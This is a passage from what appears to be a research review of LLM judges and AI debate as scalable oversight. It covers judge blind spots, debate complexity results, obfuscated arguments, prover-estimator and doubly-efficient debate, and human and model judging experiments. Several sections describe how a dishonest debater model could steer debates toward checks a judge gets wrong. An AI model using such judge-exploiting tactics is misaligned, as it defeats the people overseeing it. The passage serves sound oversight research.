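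GPT-4 may already know what "coherent" means and not need a definition, or it may ignore the rubric and grade by its own taste, which happens to match ours. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations because, as *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out, most grading schemes reward what a language model would have learned to favor anyway. To tell them apart, you would need a rubric that rewards something unusual. For example, a teacher might want a clumsy paragraph for her students to correct, so the smoothest answer would be the worst one.

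Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, instead checked whether judges' overall verdicts followed from their own scores. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers looked for the weights β that best predicted the verdict o from the five scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

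The last term, ε, is whatever the scores leave unexplained. If a judge just added up its scores, ε would be zero. But the scores left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without its written reasoning, DeepSeek's figure rose to around 90%. More complicated formulas explained very little more.

Some of this might be good judging. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question, and a judge that gave safety more weight in a medical question would not fit a single set of weights. But changing weights can explain only part of it, because they barely change the total when the five scores barely differ. For most pairs of criteria, the rankings had a correlation above 0.93, so an answer's marks for style and safety tended to rise and fall together. It looks as if the judges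 scored all five criteria from one general impression, then based the verdict partly on something else.

The final leaderboard showed none of this. The benchmark converts verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, and after this conversion the five criteria seemed to explain almost everything. A combined score can also hide a change that somebody cares about. When Zhou and Shbita changed the prompts for models that draw diagrams from descriptions, one model's score for logic rose from 68 to 81 while its overall score fell. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the diagrams are for.

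Clear criteria don't settle how many marks an omission should lose, either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam essay scores of 1, 7 and 8, while three models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave the 1 did so because the candidate had left out the decisive section of the law, on good faith. The models noticed the missing citation, and one called the section decisive, but they all classed the reasoning as acceptable. (Another thought the candidate had made the good-faith argument without citing the section, which the examiner denied.) A 1 makes sense if the exam is there to stop people who can't find the controlling law from practicing, and a 7 makes sense if it tests whether they can reason toward a sound result. The models agreed so closely that someone who saw only their scores couldn't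 tell how far apart the examiners were.

### What does the judge need to see?

Sometimes a judge misses an error only because it lacks the relevant document. A user asked a system what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge model given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

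*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judges could see while keeping the rest of the setup as similar as possible. In one test, three judges had to decide whether claims were supported by a document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims left alone, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

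Giving the judge more material didn't always help. For news summaries, the judge scored 0.769 with the original article. When the researchers added a correct summary written by a person, the score fell to 0.618, because the judge began to flag accurate sentences that the person's summary left out. The judge seems to have treated one example of good work as the only acceptable answer. On questions with a single right answer, adding a reference answer improved the judge.

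Feedback from a judge that can't see what an answer has to satisfy may be worse than no feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. In a further test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and its feedback did nearly as much damage. The team had written down its predictions beforehand, and only 32 of the 81 it tested met their targets, so these measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them.

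All of these experiments concern facts and requirements. Very few test how a judge's grading changes when it knows the user's reason for asking. Kumar and colleagues did test whether seeing the question helps. On one set of factual questions it hurt, and the judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. They suspect that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and grade against that, although the two prompts also differed in other ways.

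Even in research on "context", the word usually means something narrower than purpose. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, in which the context is material that the judge must treat as the reference. User profiles come closer to purpose. A drinking game, for example, may be harmless for one person and dangerous for a recovering alcoholic. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, common safety judges such as Llama Guard have very high false negative rates when judging safety for a particular user. But a profile describes who is asking, so a judge still has to work out what that person needs.

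### The coffee order that nobody failed

The best-documented failure in a working product comes from an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the agent's built-in quality checks with a thorough human review of the transcripts. A program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer turns. A judge model passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

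In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

The judge did best on faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. Most of the problems it missed spanned several messages. The agent added items to the cart that nobody had ordered, or failed to place an order after the customer had clearly confirmed it. If a customer asked about caffeine and then said "just confirm my order", the agent could lose track of which order she meant. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, remembered a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge classified the problem as one of brand voice.

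The judge often detected that something was wrong. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of these described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. It scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice, because the rubric had no category for safety or for keeping track of an order. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found across all batches fell into areas that the rubric didn't cover. The judge's notes had no effect, because the gate that passed or failed conversations never read its scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

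The figure of zero out of 23 therefore mainly reflects decisions by the people who wrote the rubric and built the gate, and it is weak evidence of what the model could detect. The exact rates also come from a single product, and the generated conversations included an unusually high number of difficult orders.

Here the gate's failure rate of 0% was a useless lower bound on the share of bad conversations. Zhang, Wang and Lei show how a developer might correct such figures. If a gate catches a fifth of all bad conversations and never fails a good one, a reported rate of 10% means that about 50% are bad. If it also fails 5% of the good ones, the estimate drops to about 33%. A reported rate of 0% can't be scaled up this way, so somebody has to read the transcripts.

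### Which failures would more subject knowledge cure?

One way to find out is to give the judge the facts and see whether the mistake goes away. GPT-4o's trouble with finance questions largely disappeared when it had an expert's answer. The judge that accepted the reply about the second floor changed its verdict when it saw the passages. A judge that knew more mathematics would presumably also be less likely to overrate a well-written wrong proof.

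The judge in the medicines example had the facts it needed. It had identified that the answer was about the wrong drug, and more knowledge of pharmacology wouldn't have changed its verdict. Similarly, the models that marked the Thai essay had identified which section was missing, and the coffee judge had detected that something had gone wrong with the order. They lacked information about how much these problems mattered, which depends on what the exam or the quality check is for.

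Even knowing the purpose might not be enough. The medicines judge may have understood what the developer wanted but thought it had no authority to go beyond the guideline, like the umpires who called George Brett out while believing the result was unfair. In that case the developer has to give it permission as well as information. She may not want to, because if she is only counting how often the chatbot invents facts, the answer about the wrong drug should pass, and a judge that failed it out of concern for the patient would make her count wrong.

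Failures of purpose are also harder to discover. A developer can find gaps in a judge's subject knowledge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's. But a pharmacist given the same guideline as the judge may also pass the answer about the wrong drug, and the two will appear to agree. To detect the failure, the developer would have to ask the pharmacist a separate question, such as whether the answer would have been any use to the patient.

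## Can debate reduce the judge's task to one small check?

GPT-4o was a good judge of finance questions it couldn't answer itself when it was given an expert's answer. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can write such an answer. The judge rules only on the last point that the two models disagree about, which in theory can be very small.

### Ten rounds to find one number

Two models, usually called Alice and Bob in papers on debate, disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. Alice says it is 51,300, but the true total is 51,200. Adding up the list would take the judge 1,023 additions. Instead, Alice splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to 51,300. Since her total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose subtotal he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds,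 a single number remains. Alice says it is 147, the judge looks at the list and finds 47, and Alice loses.

If Alice had told the truth throughout, every half Bob could name would have been right, and she would have won. The judge did ten additions and looked up one number. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of about a million numbers takes twenty rounds. The judge never learns the true total, and it doesn't need to know whether the numbers are rainfall readings or restaurant bills.

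Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the prime numbers up to some limit. The judge adds subtotals and, at the end, tests one number to see whether it is prime. Their general result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They treat the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. What it can decide depends on who helps it:

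| Who takes part | Questions the judge can decide | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | Those it can answer itself | P |
| One model, which offers an answer | Those whose answers it can check | NP |
| Alice, then Bob, with one turn each | Those where Alice can make a claim that no reply defeats | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob, for polynomially many turns | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory | PSPACE |

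PSPACE includes problems that seem to need exponentially many steps, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. A debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both sides choose perfectly, that path leads to the same answer as searching the whole tree. They present this result as an analogy and don't expect real models to play perfectly.

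### How little can the judge read?

The judge can do even less work if Alice writes out all 1,023 additions at the start and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge then checks only that addition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of cross-examination to measure how much a judge has to read. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

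If the calculation consists of m elementary steps, each with two inputs and one output, the judge reads log₂ m bits to see which step Bob has pointed to. It then reads three more, for the step's output and its two inputs:

bits inspected ≤ log₂ m + 3

If every one of n input bits can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least about log₂ n bits. This is because a judge that reads b bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has fewer than 2ᵇ different positions it could read across all possible runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading some fixed multiple of log n bits are essentially the ones in PSPACE, so the judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that debate can decide efficiently.

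Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, regardless of how hard the problem is. By their formula, however, 20 is the minimum. A calculation with a million steps could take 23 bits, and one with a million cubed steps could take 63, which is still few. But each check in this theory concerns a logic gate, and assessing one doesn't require good judgment. The researchers leave open how the count changes when the judge must also consult human values.

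### Which numbers belong in the total?

Suppose Alice and Bob instead dispute a charity's accounts. Alice says it has $300,000 in reserve, and Bob says $100,000. By repeatedly halving the list of entries, they soon narrow the dispute to a $200,000 legacy that the donor left for a new roof. The judge looks up the entry and finds that the amount is correct, but Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the legacy belongs in the total. It does if the reader wants to know what the charity owns, but not if a bank wants to know whether the charity can pay its staff next spring.

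The debate has still been useful, because it found the one entry out of a thousand that mattered. Alice and Bob can keep arguing, perhaps by quoting the bank's letter, but then the judge has to understand what the bank is asking for. Alternatively, somebody could decide in advance that money with conditions doesn't count, much as baseball put its strike zone into numbers. The judge could apply that rule without knowing the reason for it, but would then leave out the legacy even if the will allowed the charity to spend the money on wages in an emergency, which the bank would want to know.

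Even in the sum example, the judge may have to rule against a debater whose answer is right. Suppose Alice gives the correct total but carelessly makes one subtotal 300 too high and another 300 too low. Bob traces one of these errors to a single number, and the judge must rule against Alice. That verdict may be good for training, since debaters learn to be accurate at every step, but it is bad for someone who only wants the total.

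Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find this sort of rule unintuitive. In their game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, but a judge may be tempted to keep believing a more convincing argument that nobody has refuted. They say explicit instructions will be important in that case. A judge could follow the instructions without knowing why they are there, as long as somebody had thought about what the verdicts were for.

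### What if the judge gets the last check wrong?

Suppose that the judge would give the wrong ruling on one final check in 1,000, because it always misreads certain entries, and that these entries are scattered independently through the list. If neither debater can tell which entries they are, a debate will end at one of them about once in 1,000 times. But Alice decides where to put her lie. The chance that the list contains at least one entry that the judge would misjudge is

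1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%

If there is such an entry and Alice knows where it is, she can misstate it and tell the truth about all the others. Every accurate challenge Bob can make then leads to the check that the judge gets wrong. A dishonest Bob can do the same to an honest Alice by steering the debate toward a true entry that the judge will reject.

To keep the chance of such a weak spot below 1%, the judge could err on no more than about one check in 100,000. Longer lists make a weak spot more likely. A single check can settle a dispute about a million numbers, but a dishonest debater can search all million for one the judge will get wrong. Irving and colleagues argued that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice. That threshold may be very high if the debaters know which mistakes the judge makes, and a model could learn this by arguing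 before the same judge many times.

Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggested, among other remedies, a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. If three judges each err on one check in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on about three checks in a million. The chance that the list contains a weak spot then falls from 64% to about 0.3%.

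That improvement depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose all the judges share a tenth of their errors, so that one check in 10,000 fools them all. The chance of a weak spot is then about 10%, and adding more judges hardly reduces it. If they share all their errors, the chance stays at 64%.

In a 2026 paper, Voudouris, Witte and Akata call for solutions to "judge hacking", in which debaters win by exploiting a judge's flaws. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might prevent this. But a majority vote preserves any bias that most of the jurors share. Voudouris and colleagues also stress a jury's performance on the worst claim a debater can steer it toward, rather than its average accuracy. In the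 calculation, a judge that was 99.9% accurate on average was still exposed nearly two-thirds of the time.

Language models may not differ enough from one another to make good jurors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury significantly outperformed the best single judge on any set of cases, and the judges often made the same confident mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from enlarging juries of models from three members to seven. Jurors who all misunderstand what the charity's accounts are for would likewise share their mistakes, even if each could read a ledger well.

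### When neither side can find the mistake

Bob won the dispute about the sum because he could add, so at every round he knew which half was wrong. The original theory guarantees such knowledge by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have.

Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong, but he can't tell which range contains a factor. If each round halves the range, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row, with a roughly even chance each time. He will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor, and lose.

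This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice doesn't know where her mistake is either, so she needs no special knowledge to exploit it. A judge who knew some number theory could ask for the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the rest, but many disputes have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem also arose by itself in earlier experiments.

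### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to stop Alice from leaving anything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which she writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. An honest Bob can find the error by going through the steps, which takes little more work than producing them. Alice can't use her trick with the prime number, because a list of every possible factor would be far too long to write down.

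They prove that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When the judge's answers are consistent, the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument becomes. They call the protocol doubly efficient because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

People don't always agree, so the paper also gives a version for uncertain judgments. In its example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and asks a model to review the studies, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

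This version works well only if small changes in the raters' opinions have small effects on the conclusion. Specifically, if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question put to the raters, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K·δ, for some modest number K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgment at the disputed step. The proof is valid even with numbers this large, but anyone who wanted to run the protocol would need to keep them small.

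The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this may overestimate the debaters' ability. The theory allows for raters who disagree with one another, but not for raters who are reliably wrong about some questions. The researchers list whether debate can still work with such raters as an open problem.

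The biggest drawback is the amount of writing. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The halving game was appealing in large part because nobody had to do this.

### Putting the burden on Alice

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, keeps the short game but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. She earns points for exposing errors and inconsistencies in his estimates, and the last estimate is compared with a human judgment.

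Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of her number into ten ranges, and only one contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each a 10% chance. Alice can't locate the factor either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither can find.

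Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a positive score against any Bob if she can split her claim into sub-claims that she can answer and that stably support it. The stakes rise each round, so even if Bob's estimates are dishonest for most of the debate, she can win back her losses when a human judgment finally exposes him. They also prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who can keep her from gaining much from wrong answers, and he doesn't need vastly more computing power than she has.

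The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still lie successfully on a particular one, and the Bob who defeats her may depend on the strategy she has chosen. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. With ten sub-claims this factor exceeds a billion, so Alice has to keep her lists short.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the whole. More exactly, if each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ·ε of changing, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The definition in the paper's first version was wrong, which left an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

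If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. They also think we should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments.

### How much can depend on one claim?

In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on some question support her view, and she and Bob have agreed that a majority is enough. If her conclusion is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. So if Bob picks a paper at random from those she counted, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one. In this example, ρ is 4.

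Now suppose Alice claims that only 50 of 99 papers support her. A single bad one would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, he can instead show that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, without needing to know which ones are false, and the debate moves on to it. The probability of picking each sub-claim is calculated from the structure of the argument.

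If the debate goes d levels deep, a lie reaches the final check with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, and the judge then catches it. If a conclusion rests on 99 papers, each paper on 99 claims, and each of those claims on 99 more, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so about 290 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would expose it with 99% probability.

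The sum of 1,024 numbers does badly on this measure. One wrong number makes the total wrong, so ρ is 2 in each of the ten rounds. If Bob picked halves at random, he might catch Alice only once in 1,024 debates. The halving game was efficient because Bob could add, and he would lose that advantage in a dispute where he couldn't tell which half was wrong.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for every question separately and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can use substantially fewer than ρᵈ judgments if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not inspect, as all the earlier theory does.

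Before the debate starts, Alice, Bob and the judge must agree on how the sub-claims combine. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everybody accepts, such as a majority of papers. A majority might be enough for a student deciding whether to drink coffee before an exam, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug for newborn babies might refuse because of one sound study that found serious harm, even if fifty others found none. The debaters can't discover the right rule through the debate, because they need a rule to begin, and a judge who sees only the last paper can't notice that the rule is wrong.

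## Do weak judges decide better after hearing a debate?

The guarantees for debate assume that the debaters play almost perfectly and that the judge rules on one small step. Most experiments use looser conditions. The judge reads an entire short debate, and researchers who already know the right answer count how often the judge finds it. Debate has helped judges in some of these experiments but not in others.

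### When the judge hasn't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could show short quotations from it to a judge who hadn't. Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half of the cases. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

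*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the same kind of stories with stronger model debaters, and this time debate clearly won:

| Help the judge received | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also had the models write several arguments and submit the most persuasive one. Judges then became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancy, which is consistent with the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Still, a model that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time.

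In both experiments the debaters gave the judge evidence it didn't have, which may be most of the reason they helped. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but half of the consultants were arguing for a wrong answer, so a judge that answers alone is a more informative comparison. Compared with that judge, debate brought a small gain or none on the questions with no hidden text. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse on them after hearing a debate than when answering alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge arguments.

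They also let the models choose which answer to defend, as an adviser normally would. When the model chose wrongly, the judge was much more likely to notice if an opponent argued back. But having an opponent also made the judge trust the model somewhat less when it had chosen correctly.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), no model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. One model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, states whether it agrees, and both then make short speeches. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with a setup that has no critic, in which the proposer defends its own solution. In both setups, the judge sees the whole problem and solution.

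The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a correct program has to pass a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where a model must infer a rule from examples and produce exactly the right grid.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a judge can score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

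F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and then averaged the two results. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100. It is 75% accurate. Its F1 is 0.86 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", because it never caught a wrong solution, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

Debate raised this score substantially in three of the five pairings:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy → debate) |
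|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first figure depends on the judge's instructions. The researchers originally warned the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and had it work through an example before ruling. When they removed these warnings, the judge improved by about eight points in consultancy but hardly changed in debate, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

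Most of the benefit came from catching mistakes. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected many correct solutions when it judged them without the critic's opinion. Seeing that opinion raised the share of correct solutions it accepted by 33 points.

### The critic has to know more, and the judge has to check

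Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

In the two pairings that failed, the critic's verdicts were about as good as those the judge reached from the solution alone, so the critic could not help the judge. The models in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough for a critic to help.

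To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had checked anything for itself. For example, if a critic objects that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace that input through the program, or it can write that the proposer is confident and the critic has concerns, then pick a side. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked for itself 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer and 31% of the time when it also heard a critic.

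These conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results don't show what happens when a careful judge hears a critic that is no better, or when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check carefully. The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic they listened to, so a developer could have adopted the critic's verdict directly and done about as well. The judge would be worth using if the critic had a reason to mislead it, but the critic had no such reason in this experiment.

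The results for the first pairing show how little of the debate was necessary. Elasky and colleagues reran the judging with a stronger model, and varied how much of the exchange each judge saw:

| What the judge saw | Macro-F1 with Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Macro-F1 with Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and proposer's defense | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and the critic's first opinion | 0.846 | 0.847 |
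| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first opinion reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution, the score didn't reliably improve, and with the smallest judge it fell.

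The stronger judge gained only 3.3 points from debate because it could already assess most solutions alone. The weaker judge got subject knowledge it lacked from a critic, as GPT-4o did from expert answers to the finance questions, though a critic's opinion is less reliable than an expert's answer.

### Judges who start out wrong

A judge may also begin with a firm opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge claims, for example that cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups. Consultancy changed overall accuracy little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

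That average includes a large drop among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% after consultancy. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 40% of the time, compared with 61% for skeptical participants. Having an opponent argue for the right answer seems to offer some protection against being talked out of it.

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also think US policy on them in the 1970s was only about exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market. About half the participants started with a false general belief of this kind. Each person picked one of two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

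The five experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main result for debate comes from only one experiment. In that experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who went through debate. Accuracy did not clearly change among those who went through consultancy instead, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group's gain probably overstates the benefit of debate a little. The group started below 50%, so its score would have risen even if people had learned nothing and guessed afresh. The consultancy group didn't start below 50%, so the final scores are a fairer comparison, and they differ by about nine points. Even after the debate, people did only moderately better than chance. The benefit may extend beyond the statement in dispute. When the researchers asked a further group about a different statement on the same subject, 58.4% answered correctly, though that wasn't significantly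 better than chance.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

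The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so a debate could add little and could still mislead them. The people could answer fewer on their own, so they had more to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain the earlier results with hidden stories. It doesn't explain the result for Gemma-3-4B, which lacked much of the information but ended up guessing. A very weak judge may be unable to use the arguments at all, as Gemma 7B was in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

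To make the models more like the people, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then tended to reinforce whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given. Its accuracy rose slightly with the true belief, from 91% to 93%, and fell with the false one, from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if it heard strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions, unlike a person who is wrong about supersonic aircraft.

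### Are several judges better than one?

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several people into a vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These are the largest gains in the study, but voting contributed little to them. Individuals in the same experiments were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added about one point and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. A majority of three such people would be right about 66% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. Weighting helped because confidence was somewhat informative. People who were at least 75% sure after the debate were right 74% of the time.

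Talking it over added nothing. Groups that discussed the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of models did not gain significantly from voting, whether or not the votes were weighted. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. In panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the only judge with the wrong answer.

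Panels of different models did better. Seven mixed judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, and the mistaken minority now gave in more often. But the researchers had also given the mixed judges different personal backgrounds to act out, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models.

Other studies of model panels are no more encouraging. Yang and colleagues also found only small gains when jurors made the same errors, and they recommend that anyone who uses a jury report how much its errors overlap as well as its size. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models on a simpler task, marking an answer right or wrong when given the correct answer. A majority vote among three of the best judges added 0.06 percentage points to accuracy. When the judges criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own, accuracy fell in every arrangement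 tested. The researchers call this a debate, though the judges are arguing among themselves rather than listening to debaters.

### Does the smoother talker win?

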